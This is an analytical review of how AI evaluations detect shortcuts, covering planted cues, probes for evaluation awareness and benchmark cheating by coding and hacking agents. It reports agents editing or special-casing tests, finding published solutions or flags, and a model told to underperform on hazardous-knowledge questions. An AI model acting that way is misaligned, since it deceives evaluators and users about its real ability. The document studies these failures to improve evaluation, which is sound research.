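In real data, a cue seldom matches the label every time. *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement* (Singh, 2026) varied how often the cue matched the label when training two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. The first cue was letter case, with negative film reviews in capitals and positive ones in lower case. The second was an opening label, "Speaker 1:" for positive reviews and "Speaker 2:" for negative ones. The third was a natural cue in MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, where the second sentence is more likely to follow from the first if it repeats many of the same words.

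With no letter-case cue in training, Llama scored 93.2% on ordinary reviews. When 99% of the training reviews had the cue, it scored 49.0%, about the same as guessing. Gemma's score fell from 91.8% to 60.2%. Most of Llama's loss came as the share of training reviews with the cue rose from 95% to 99%. The gap between its scores on reviews with and without the cue was 14.4 points at 90%, 17.8 points at 95%, and 51 points at 99%.

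The number of exceptions may matter as well as their share. If 95% of 2,000 training reviews contain the cue, 100 lack it, but at 99% only 20 do. In a later experiment with 10,000 reviews, again at 99%, Llama scored 69.6% on ordinary reviews, perhaps because its training data included 100 exceptions. But Gemma scored 61.2%, hardly better than before.

The speaker prefix produced smaller gaps, 30 points for Llama and 15 for Gemma, but the comparison with letter case may not be fair. The SST-2 film reviews are normally in lower case. If Singh left them that way, the ordinary test reviews all carried the cue for "positive", and a model that followed letter case would call them all positive and be right about half the time. The reviews in the prefix test had no prefix. Reversing each cue in its test would make the two comparable, since a model that followed only the cue would then score 0% on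 either test.

Singh also tested whether a model's activations can show when a cue will do harm. He trained one probe to read the label and another to read the cue, then measured how closely their directions match:

overlap = |cos(w_label, w_cue)|

Here each w is the list of weights that a probe gives to the activations. An overlap of 0 means the two directions are unrelated, and 1 means they are the same. For capitals, the overlap rose early in training and stayed high. Penalising this overlap during training raised accuracy without the cue by 10 points for both capitals and word overlap. For the speaker prefix, where the overlap was already below 0.01 in this experiment, the penalty changed Llama's accuracy from 86.0% to 85.8%.

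Singh concludes that a cue does little harm if its direction stays separate from the label's. The results for Llama in the first experiment don't fit this well. The overlap between the cue and label directions stayed between roughly 0.09 and 0.15 for both cues, yet the speaker prefix produced a gap of 30 points and word overlap only 15. A gate that accepted models with low overlap between these directions could have accepted Llama despite the 30-point gap. The benefit of the penalty also needs checking, because all four improvements are exactly 10.0 points, which would be surprising in separate training runs.

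### A gate with measured errors

Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Modality Decides?*, use planted cues to measure the errors of a gate for classifiers that take an image and a text together. Their method, counterfactual modality attribution, flags a prediction for review if the classifier relied on the image or the text in an unusual way. It first looks for small, realistic edits to the image and text that together change the prediction. It then mixes the original and edited versions and calculates

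image = v(image) − v(neither)

text = v(text) − v(neither)

interaction = v(both) − v(image) − v(text) + v(neither)

Here v(image) is the log-odds of the original prediction when only the image is in its original form, and the other terms work the same way. If v is 4 for both, 3 for the image alone, −1 for the text alone and −2 for neither, the three contributions are 5, 1 and 0, so the prediction depends mostly on the image.

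A chest X-ray classifier should use the image, so relying on it isn't a fault in itself. The gate therefore compares each input's three contributions with those of a reference group and measures the distance to the input's 25th-nearest neighbour in that group. It ranks the input by this distance, and a review threshold of 0.10 flags inputs that rank among the most unusual 10%.

Hasić and colleagues planted three rare cues. In a set of handwritten digit images, a small corner marker indicated the digit 0 in 2% of the images, and a line of text revealed the digit in another 2%. In a set of chest X-rays, a hospital marker identified abnormal cases in 6% of the images. They tested the gate only on cases where the classifier had followed the cue against the other evidence.

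| Inputs | Flagged at 0.05 | Flagged at 0.10 | Flagged at 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, image cue | 86.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Digits, text cue | 61.9% | 73.8% | 81.0% |
| X-rays, image cue | 93.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Digits, no cue | 0% | 0% | 4.4% |
| X-rays, no cue | 0% | 0% | 6.7% |

At 0.10, the gate caught every image shortcut, missed about a quarter of the text shortcuts and raised no false alarms. But there were only 25 inputs without a cue, 15 digits and 10 X-rays. Hasić and colleagues ran the method three times on each, which shows how stable its output is but doesn't add new inputs. If the true false-alarm rate is p, the chance of no alarms in 25 independent inputs is (1 − p)²⁵. This falls to 5% when

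p = 1 − 0.05^(1/25) ≈ 0.11

The result therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only false-alarm rates above about 11%. The limit is 18% for the digits alone and 26% for the X-rays alone.

The threshold also gives a reason to expect some false alarms. At 0.10, it flags any input that looks as unusual as the most unusual tenth of the reference group. That group included a few inputs with planted cues. If those were the most unusual, the threshold would still flag about 6% of ordinary inputs. At that rate, 25 ordinary inputs would produce no false alarms about a fifth of the time.

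The gate checks for unusual predictions, so it can miss a shortcut that the classifier uses often. Only four of the 100 X-rays in the reference group had the hospital marker, so the 25th-nearest neighbour of a marked X-ray had to be unmarked. If 40 had carried the marker, that neighbour could have been marked too, and the prediction would have looked normal. Hasić and colleagues acknowledge that the gate may miss common shortcuts.

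### Coding tasks that cannot be passed honestly

An evaluator can also remove the honest way to pass instead of adding a cue. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) takes existing programming tasks and changes their tests to contradict the written specification. In the one-off version, a single test requires a wrong answer, such as 3 where the specification implies 2. In the conflicting version, the wrong test is added alongside the correct one, so the two contradict each other. Any program that passes must break the specification, for example by recognising the wrong test's input and returning the answer that test requires.

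A language model wrote the altered tests, so some might have been possible to pass. For tasks based on SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software, Zhong and colleagues ran each altered test on the original correct repair and on the unrepaired code, both of which should fail. This check removed 8.8% of the one-off tests and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. They couldn't run it for LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming puzzles, because they had no standard solutions.

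GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks based on SWE-bench but only 2.9% of those based on LiveCodeBench. The two sets differ in tools as well as problems, since the model had tools such as a text editor only for the SWE-bench tasks. Prompt wording also mattered. GPT-5 passed 92% of the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks under a loosely worded prompt and 1% under one that told it to stop and explain any flawed test.

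Two later studies give rates for newer models. For *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) wrote 20 small Python tasks, such as checking for palindromes, each with one test that contradicts the specification. Every model tried each task under six conditions. Ozer and Nti counted a run as cheating if the agent edited the test file or wrote a program that passed the bad test. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) used the LiveCodeBench tasks from *ImpossibleBench*.

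| Model | Cheating in Ozer and Nti's tasks | Passes on Ghosh's one-off tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 of 120 | 5 of 90 (6%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 120 | 39 of 90 (43%) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | – | 2 of 60 (3%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 of 120 (86%) | – |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 of 120 (69%) | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 of 120 (65%) | – |
| Kimi K3 | 83 of 120 (69%) | – |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 of 120 (100%) | – |

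Ozer and Nti added Kimi and Gemini after the registered part of their study, so they treat those two results as exploratory.

Sonnet's results differ too much for chance to explain. Even if Ozer and Nti's 120 runs count as only 20 independent tasks, a model that cheats 43% of the time would almost never complete all 20 without cheating. The difference may come from Ghosh's harder problems, the different instructions, or the report that Ozer and Nti's agents wrote as part of the task, in which they could explain the conflict. The two Claude models did so in 238 of 240 runs. Zhong and colleagues found that letting GPT-5 stop and flag a problem for a human cut its cheating on conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9%, although this helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less.

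People can reasonably disagree about what a pass implies about a model's honesty. Ozer and Nti told their agents to follow the specification, but also told them that the task would be accepted when all the tests passed. When they added an instruction to put the specification first and leave a contradictory test failing, none of the seven models cheated in 280 runs. Many of the original passes may therefore reflect a choice between conflicting instructions. Kimi clearly explained the conflict to the user in 70 of its 83 cheating runs, while Gemini did so in none of its 120. Honesty matters less for a shortcut gate, because in either case the passing score isn't evidence that the model can write a correct program.

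A model that can solve a task doesn't need a shortcut, so the 43% rate on impossible tasks doesn't mean that 43% of Sonnet's passes on ordinary tasks are shortcuts. The correction used for the Ukrainian exam, which divides the score's excess over the shortcut rate by the largest possible excess, gives a rough estimate of the share of tasks that a model solves honestly. For a score of 0.80 and a shortcut rate of 0.43, that is (0.80 − 0.43) / (1 − 0.43), or about 0.65. This assumes that the model can see the tests that grade it, and that it takes shortcuts as often on ordinary tasks it can't solve as on impossible ones. The second assumption probably makes the estimate too low, because Zhong and colleagues found that models cheated more on impossible versions of easy tasks, and the ordinary tasks that a model can't solve are mostly hard.

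### Checking the detectors

Impossible tasks can also show how many shortcuts a detector misses, because an agent can pass them only by taking a shortcut. Zhong and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 to read transcripts of such passes and decide whether the agent had cheated. The models caught 86–89% of the cases based on LiveCodeBench but only 42–65% of those based on SWE-bench. In one case that Opus missed, the agent had justified breaking the specification as "backward compatibility".

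In Ghosh's study, Claude Sonnet 5.5 caught all 55 known cheats, while a set of fixed rules caught 27. All 55 cheats changed the program to fit the failing test, so Sonnet's result rules out a miss rate above about 5% only for cheats of that kind. The difference from the earlier results could come from a better detector, easier cases or both.

False alarms are harder to count because the runs presumed honest may not be. Sonnet flagged 5 of 202 supposedly honest passes, about 2.5%, but this may overstate its error rate. In three of the five, the agent had written its program to fit a test that contradicted the task's specification, this time because of a defect in the original task. In the other two, it had tried to install a software package. Zhong and colleagues found that most of the flagged passes they examined on ordinary tasks were real cheating, so they treat the share of ordinary passes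 flagged only as an upper limit on the false-alarm rate.

### Cues that nobody planted

All these error rates depend on which shortcuts the experimenters chose. An experimenter who plants a marker in the corner of an image knows where it is, how often it occurs and which label it indicates, and can adjust the gate until it detects the marker. An unknown cue might be spread across a whole text or appear only in the relation between two inputs.

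Ranking methods can perform worse even when the planted cue becomes only slightly more complex. Filippova and Ebert report that these methods easily find a single planted word, but not all of them find a pair of words whose order matters. They also report that a method that works for one model may fail for another. They studied only cues made of words and say that evaluators should repeat the procedure for cues based on syntax or on overlap between texts.

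A gate's failure on planted cues is more informative than its success. A gate that misses a cue its own designers planted is unlikely to catch subtler shortcuts, but one that catches every planted cue may still miss other kinds. Success would be more convincing if one team planted cues of several kinds and strengths and a second team set the gate without knowing what they were. Even then, the measured errors would cover only what the first team had thought of, so evaluators also need to examine shortcuts that agents find unprompted in real tests.

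## Evidence from inside the model

The gates described so far are based on a model's answers. An evaluator who has the model's weights can also examine its activations, the numbers that each layer computes as the model processes a text. She usually does this with a probe, which she trains to read one property from those numbers.

Suppose she wants to know whether a model internally distinguishes test questions from the requests of real users. She runs it on 1,000 prompts of each kind and saves the activations at one layer for the last token of each prompt, perhaps 4,000 numbers. She then fits a weight for each number so that

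score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

comes out high for test questions and low for user requests, and checks the probe on prompts she held back. A simpler method sets each weight to the average activation on test questions minus the average on user requests. Either way, the weights define a direction in the space of activations.

High accuracy on the held-back prompts shows that the activations differ between the two groups, but not why. A language model needs information about length, layout and vocabulary to continue a text, so its activations reflect all three. If most test questions have four lettered options and the user requests have none, a probe can reach nearly 100% accuracy by detecting the options.

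### Random and shuffled labels

A probe can also succeed by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with probes that read each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict these tags. A probe can do this control task only by recognising each word and remembering its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus its accuracy on the control task.

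A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the random tags, so its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5, so it could have reached most of its accuracy by memorising the usual tag of each word. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real task by 0.1 points.

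The control score depends on the activations as well as the probe. On ELMo's second layer, the linear probe scored about 65% on the random tags, probably because word identity is harder to read there. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) also questions the assumption that success on random tags can come only from the probe. Its prompt-based method scored 74% on them, which would make it the least selective method in the study, although another comparison in the study gave evidence against this. Evaluators therefore need a new control baseline for every layer and model they probe.

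Other studies shuffle the real labels. *Refit the Probe* (2026) does this for small models trained on formal tasks such as matching nested brackets. On the bracket task, probes trained on the real labels scored 100%, while probes trained on shuffled labels scored within 0.1 points of 24.2%, the score achievable from position in the sequence alone.

Shuffling the labels can't reveal that a probe is relying on the layout of the questions. If every test question is multiple-choice and no user request is, a probe that detects lettered options scores 100% on the real labels and about 50% on shuffled ones, because shuffling breaks the label's link to the layout as well as its link to the property of interest. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the target property, but this probe would have high selectivity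 while detecting only the layout.

A better control shuffles labels only among items that share the suspected cue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies this control to probes that predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could use position as a cue. When the study shuffled labels only within each position, all 50 of its main probes still outperformed their controls. The same control would work for layout only if the evaluator has test questions and user requests in both layouts.

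### Probes for evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a safety test might behave better during the test than in use. Asking the model directly whether it is being tested is a poor way to measure this awareness, since the question itself suggests a test.

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, looked for evaluation awareness in the activations of Llama-3.3-70B. They built their main probe from pairs of texts in which the model appears to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether it is being evaluated. They scored the probe on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), which labels each prompt as testing or deployment.

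Nguyen and colleagues evaluated the probe using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen deployment prompt. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The probe reached 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length, 0.598 for the number of special characters and 0.517 for a random direction. They conclude that the probe detects meaningful features of evaluation awareness and not just spurious correlations.

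The probe clearly outperforms those two cues, but the prompts contain much stronger ones. The SAD test prompts are artificial multiple-choice questions, and the deployment prompts are real user requests. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) reports a score of 0.993 for a classifier trained on the words alone. That classifier learned from SAD's labels and the probe did not, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. Even so, a high score on these prompts is weak evidence of awareness, because vocabulary and layout separate the two groups almost perfectly.

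The random direction is also too easy to beat. Nguyen and colleagues chose the best of 80 layers for their probe by its score on the same SAD prompts, but tested the random direction only at that layer. Noël built directions from another team's prompt pairs, randomly reversing which prompt in each pair counted as the test, and kept the best layer each time. For Qwen2.5-7B, these meaningless directions averaged an AUROC of about 0.70 or 0.72, depending on the prompt format, while the other team's published score was 0.69. Noël did not repeat this for Llama-3.3-70B, so how far 0.816 exceeds the average for meaningless directions in that model is unknown.

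A probe's score can depend more on the wording of the prompts that define its direction than on the model. Noël wrapped identical tasks in 36 combinations of "test" and "deployment" wording and scored four sizes of Qwen2.5 with each. The correlation between model size and score ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 across the combinations. A single probe score is therefore weak evidence that one model is more aware than another.

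### Crossing layout with context

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) used four groups of prompts to separate layout from context. The first group contained formal test questions from standard benchmarks, and the second contained casual user requests from ShareGPT, a collection of real conversations. For the third, another model rewrote user requests as benchmark questions. The fourth contained opening lines from MuTual, a test of reasoning about dialogues. The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters and the casual requests 113, so Devbunova matched these two groups for length.

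Using Llama-3.1-8B, she trained a standard probe to distinguish benchmark questions from casual requests, where layout and context vary together. She also trained a paired probe on all four groups.

| Prompts | Standard probe says "evaluation" | Paired probe says "evaluation" |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Dialogue lines from a test | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Casual user requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
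| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

Putting user requests into a benchmark layout raised the standard probe's rate from 0% to 94.5%. Rewriting them in a formal academic tone without that layout had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to layout rather than tone.

The result shows that a probe trained in the standard way can't distinguish recognising a test from recognising a layout. It doesn't prove that the model lacks evaluation awareness, and Devbunova does not claim that it does. A person who saw a user's request turned into a four-option exam question would probably also guess that it came from a test.

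The paired probe's success is harder to interpret. The opening lines of dialogues give little sign that they belong to a test, yet the probe labelled all of them "evaluation". Both groups of user requests came from ShareGPT, so the probe may have learned to recognise the requests' source or typical topics. Devbunova acknowledges that some groups only approximate what they represent, and that she tested one model with linear probes.

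*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gave 32 models the same four groups and measured how well the models' own answers separated tests from deployment. The best AUROC was 0.622. Gemma-2-9B had scored 0.676 on ordinary transcripts but only 0.508 here, so layout probably explains much of its earlier success.

Nayan and colleagues trained probes on original SAD prompts and tested them on rewritten versions of other SAD prompts. The probes' AUROC stayed at 0.98 or above, even as the accuracy of Gemma's answers fell from 57.5% to 33.8%. They take this as evidence of a real internal representation. But words alone are enough to score 0.993 on SAD, so the probes may have relied on vocabulary or topics that survived the rewriting.

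### Matched prompts

Another way to address the layout problem is to remove layout from the training data. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built their directions from 16 pairs of prompts that match in style, length and topic and differ only in framing, such as whether the model is told it is talking to a real user or an AI evaluator. They then tested whether each direction separated questions in MASK, an honesty benchmark, from real user prompts, with random directions as a control. In all six models, drawn from four families, the AUROC was above 0.7 at the best layer.

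This goes beyond Devbunova's single model and makes it unlikely that the probes learned layout from their training pairs, but it doesn't remove layout as a confound in the test. Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that the MASK questions and user prompts still differ in topic, style and length. A direction that separates "evaluator" from "real user" may also respond to formal or artificial text, and would score well on MASK for that reason. Testing the matched-pair directions on Devbunova's four groups would be more informative, because each layout occurs in both contexts.

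The probe scores were also only weakly related to whether the models' responses showed awareness of being tested. A language model rated how much awareness each response showed, and the correlation between this rating and the probe score stayed below 0.19 at every layer. In four of the six models, the probe's strongest correlation was weaker than the strongest one from random directions. This result is only weak evidence against the probes, because at least 93.9% of each model's responses showed no awareness, which left little variation to predict.

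*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tests probes against a clearer target, a marker that its model emits on some prompts. The best of ten probes predicted the marker with a median AUROC of 0.661 across four benchmarks. Directions built from contrasting prompts had medians between 0.45 and 0.56, and all of them fell below 0.5 on real user conversations. One direction reached 0.931 on a single benchmark and would have looked convincing if the study had used only that benchmark.

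### Information that a model may not need

Even if a probe detects the right property, that doesn't show that the model uses it. One experimenter tested whether a model's activations contain information only if predicting the next token requires it. The models were very small transformers trained on seven kinds of sequence, including board games, flight records and mazes. The experimenter published numerical predictions for mazes and web-server logs before training.

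The predictions were about how much more accurate a probe would be on a trained model than on an untrained copy. The copy is the baseline because even random weights pass on some information about the input. In a maze, the next step depends on the current cell and the goal, so the starting cell should add almost nothing late in the path. The predicted gap for the starting cell was therefore at most 0.10. The probe identified that cell 20% of the time in the trained model and 5% in the untrained one, a gap of 0.15.

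For the web-server logs, the same limit applied to the number of large responses so far in a session, and the gap was 0.29. Some of that gap could have come from position alone, because the count of large responses rises as a session goes on and training sharpens a model's record of position. After the experimenter controlled for position, a gap of 0.22 remained.

Both predictions therefore failed. Either the models carried information they didn't need, or the experimenter misjudged what they needed, since a running count might help slightly to predict the next response. In both cases, finding information in the activations did not reliably show what the task required.

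The experimenter also trained copies of the models on shuffled data, a different control from shuffling a probe's labels. For the flight records, the experimenter transplanted activations from one sequence into another and measured how far the model's behaviour followed. The effect was 0.47 for the model trained on real data, 0.31 when tokens were shuffled within each flight, and zero when they were shuffled across all flights. About two thirds of the effect therefore did not depend on the order of tokens within a flight, so the effect is weak evidence that the model tracks how a flight unfolds.

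### Changing the activations

To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers have to change its activations and see whether its behaviour changes. Nguyen and colleagues tried this by steering, which means adding a direction to the activations while the model writes. They told Llama-3.3-70B to underperform on 1,000 questions about hazardous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Adding their probe's direction recovered less than 5% of the loss, while adding a sentence to the prompt that suggested deployment recovered 83%. They suspect the model doesn't use this direction when it underperforms.

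They also steered with 15 features that a different method had extracted from the model. The best recovered 25% of the loss, but a feature for Japanese emoticons recovered almost 22%. Without such unrelated features as a control, it would have been easy to mistake the 25% for evidence that the model was using its awareness of the test.

Nayan and colleagues had more success by steering Llama-3.1-8B at three layers at once. This raised or lowered the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points, depending on which way they steered, and steering along random directions had no such effect. The direction they used therefore influences behaviour, but it may not represent evaluation awareness, because steering towards "evaluation" made the model comply with more harmful requests, whereas telling 35 models that a grader would assess their response lowered compliance by an average of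 4.8 points. That average may not hold for Llama-3.1-8B.

### A gate for each model and language

In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) combine a behavioural gate with much tighter interventions. Each prompt gives a rule, such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", followed by eight examples and a new number. They ask whether the model works out the condition (is the number greater than 5?) separately from choosing the word.

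The researchers tested three models in six languages and interpreted activations only for model-language pairs in which the model answered at least 85% of the prompts correctly. If a model can't follow the rule in Tamil, its activations on Tamil prompts can't be used to study how it follows the rule. All 18 pairs passed this gate, with a lowest accuracy of 92.6%. However, a model could also pass by using a shortcut, comparing the new number with the eight examples and ignoring the written rule.

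The main experiment uses patching. Thavarasa and Sukumar run the model on a base prompt whose correct answer is "dog", replace the model's activations at one layer with those from another prompt, the donor, and check which word the model gives. Some donors reverse the rule, so that the correct answer for numbers greater than 5 is "cat".

| Donor prompt | Donor's own answer | Expected answer if the layer carries the condition | Expected answer if the layer carries the word |
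|---|---|---|---|
| Same rule, number not greater than 5 | cat | cat | cat |
| Reversed rule, number greater than 5 | cat | dog | cat |
| Reversed rule, number not greater than 5 | dog | cat | dog |

Only the reversed-rule donors can separate the two explanations. In English prompts to Gemma-3-4B, patching layers 20 to 22 with the second donor never changed the answer, while patching them with the third changed it at least 97% of the time, as expected if those layers carry the condition. From layer 23 onward, the pattern reversed. The second donor also controls for the size of the edit, because it changes more of the prompt than the same-rule donor but doesn't change the answer when patched into layers 20 to 22.

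Other controls deal with other ways to get a false result:

- They drop any item whose donor prompts the model doesn't answer correctly, since a donor can't supply a condition that the model got wrong.
- They count a change only if "dog" and "cat" together keep a probability of at least 0.30. A patch that wrecks the output could otherwise tip the balance between two very unlikely words.
- They replace only the part of the activations that lies along a learned direction for the condition. This recovers 67% of the full effect, compared with 3% for a random direction of the same size.

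Thavarasa and Sukumar set their thresholds before running the 18 cells. A cell passed if the third donor changed the answer at least 60% of the time and the second at most 20%, at a layer chosen by a fixed rule. Seventeen cells passed. The other, Qwen3-8B in Tamil, failed because the third donor changed the answer 57% of the time. They show that this cell would pass at a nearby layer, but still count it as a failure.

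Thavarasa and Sukumar also looked for a part of the activations that chooses the answer word. In each model, they found one that switched "dog" and "cat" on every held-out item. When they applied it to rules that used "fox" and "owl", it worked at most 1.3% of the time, but in Gemma-3-4B it worked for "dog" and "cat" in Tamil and Chinese. It was therefore tied to those two words. Without the "fox" and "owl" control, it would have passed as a general mechanism for choosing answers.

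Nayan and colleagues similarly recommend treating internal evidence as diagnostic only after behavioural controls pass. That rule suits claims about how a model does something, but it is too strict for claims that a model has information it doesn't show. Llama-3.1-8B, the model they steered, scored 0.491 when its own answers were used to separate tests from deployment across Devbunova's four groups. A behavioural gate would have excluded it, although safety researchers most want to find models that recognise tests without saying so. To find such models, evaluators should start with a set of prompts in which layout and vocabulary don't predict the label, and apply the gate to the probe.

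Probes can reveal information that a model's answers don't show, and patching can distinguish two ways of reaching the same answer. Both require access to activations, so outside evaluators can use them on open-weight models but usually not on the leading commercial ones. The largest model that Thavarasa and Sukumar patched has 12 billion parameters, and they can't say whether their result holds for the most capable systems. A company could run these tests on its own models, but outsiders would need to see the control scores, the number of layers searched and the prompts used to find each direction to judge a reported AUROC of 0.8.

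## Evidence from records of agents at work

Outside evaluators rarely see a commercial model's activations, but when they test it as an agent they can read its trajectory, which records every action it took. The grader usually checks only the end result, such as whether a program passes its tests, and an agent can sometimes produce that result without doing the task. To claim that the agent has the tested ability, an evaluator therefore needs a gate on the trajectory as well as the outcome.

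Hamin and Edelman of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, described such cases in November 2025. They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how its designers built it. In solution contamination, the agent gets information that reveals the solution. In grader gaming, it satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the intended task. CAISI's *Background* to these findings explains that the evaluator's intent is what matters for measurement, so a run can count as cheating even if the agent broke no stated rule.

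CAISI searched its old trajectories with a language-model reviewer, and people confirmed each successful case.

| Benchmark | How agents passed | Share of runs, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Found solutions online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Looked up later versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fitted the code to the tests or removed checks | 0.2% |
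| CVE-Bench, internal version (attacks on known software flaws) | Caused the required effect without using the flaw | 4.8% |

The rates behind these averages differ widely between models and tasks. CAISI found five cases of fitting code to the tests when it ran five models on 498 SWE-bench tasks each. All five cases came from OpenAI's o4-mini, so the rate was 1% for that model and zero for the others. On CVE-Bench, particular tasks had loopholes that several models found. Subtracting 4.8% from every model's score would be the wrong correction for almost all of them.

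### Three ways to score a cheating run

When cheating is common, the rule for scoring it can determine the result. In June, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time. It is not how long the model can keep running (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). The tasks are more than 100 coding problems that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

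METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In some runs, Sol obtained information about hidden tests or the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

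METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

An invented example shows why the rules diverge. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of each of four lengths.

| Time a person needs | Honest passes | Honest failures | Cheating runs | Success rate if cheating fails | If discarded | If cheating passes |
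|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 hours | 7 | 2 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 8 hours | 3 | 3 | 4 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 32 hours | 0 | 2 | 8 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 |

If cheating counts as failure, the success rate falls from 0.70 at 2 hours to 0.30 at 8 hours. Interpolating on a logarithmic scale of task length, it crosses 0.50 at about 4 hours, which is the horizon. If the evaluator discards the cheating runs, the horizon is 8 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate never falls below 0.70, so the horizon is beyond the longest task and any estimate of it extrapolates past the data. METR's 270-hour figure is likewise far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

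The gap is wide because the cheating is concentrated in the long tasks, which determine the horizon. Discarding the cheating runs also leaves little data on those tasks. In the example, only two attempts remain at 32 hours. METR lost all its data on several informative long tasks this way, which is why the interval for the discard rule is so wide.

If the score is meant to measure what the model can do honestly, each rule depends on an assumption about how the model would have done had it not cheated. Counting cheating as failure assumes that it would have failed every time, and counting it as success assumes that it would have passed every time. Discarding the runs with cheating assumes that it would have passed about as often as it did in the remaining runs. If the model cheats when it is stuck, discarding those runs overestimates its ability, because the evaluator removes its hardest attempts.

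CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests discarding cheating runs when they are rare and automatically marking them as failures when they are common. Discarding rare cases is easy to accept because the three rules give almost the same score when there is little cheating. Marking cheating runs as failures suits a claim about whether an agent will do a job as asked, since a user who gets a cheated result did not get what they asked for. It is riskier for a safety claim, because every cheating run marked as a failure helps a developer argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability, even if the model could have succeeded without cheating.

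METR concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, not on the time horizon. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR says it understood this as a check for confidential information and didn't change its conclusions in response.

### Repeating the test with a warning

An evaluator can avoid some of this guesswork by rerunning the same tasks and telling the agent not to cheat. Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), of the AI security company Dreadnode, did this with Cybench in *Every Model Cheats*. Cybench consists of "capture-the-flag" puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a system or analyses files to find a secret string, the flag. The researchers gave 22 models 23 puzzles of medium difficulty and tools for searching the web.

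Without a warning, the models passed 210 of their 506 runs (41.5%). Of those passes, 78 (37.1%) involved cheating, which leaves clean solves in 26.1% of runs. The cheating figure includes passes in which the agent searched for a published walkthrough, whether or not the search helped, and passes in which it looked for the flag in its own test environment.

The Dreadnode figure is far above CAISI's 0.3% for the same benchmark, partly because its definition is broader. CAISI counted only confirmed successes and divided them by all runs. As a share of all runs, the Dreadnode figure is 15%. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from newer models and the search tools. CAISI did not forbid its agents to look up solutions either, but it caught only o3 and GPT-5 doing so successfully.

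Kouremetis and colleagues then repeated the runs with two warnings. The standard warning told agents to solve the challenge legitimately and not to search for the solution. The severe warning listed the forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure. The table uses their counts to compare the three scoring rules with what the models solved without cheating once warned, for the four models with the most cheated passes.

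| Share of tasks passed | No warning, cheating fails | No warning, discarded | No warning, cheating passes | Clean solves, standard warning | Clean solves, severe warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 26% | 39% | 42% | 36% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 35% | 100% | 83% | 87% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48% | 85% | 83% | 61% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 | 9% | 20% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13% | 30% | 39% | 43% | 43% |

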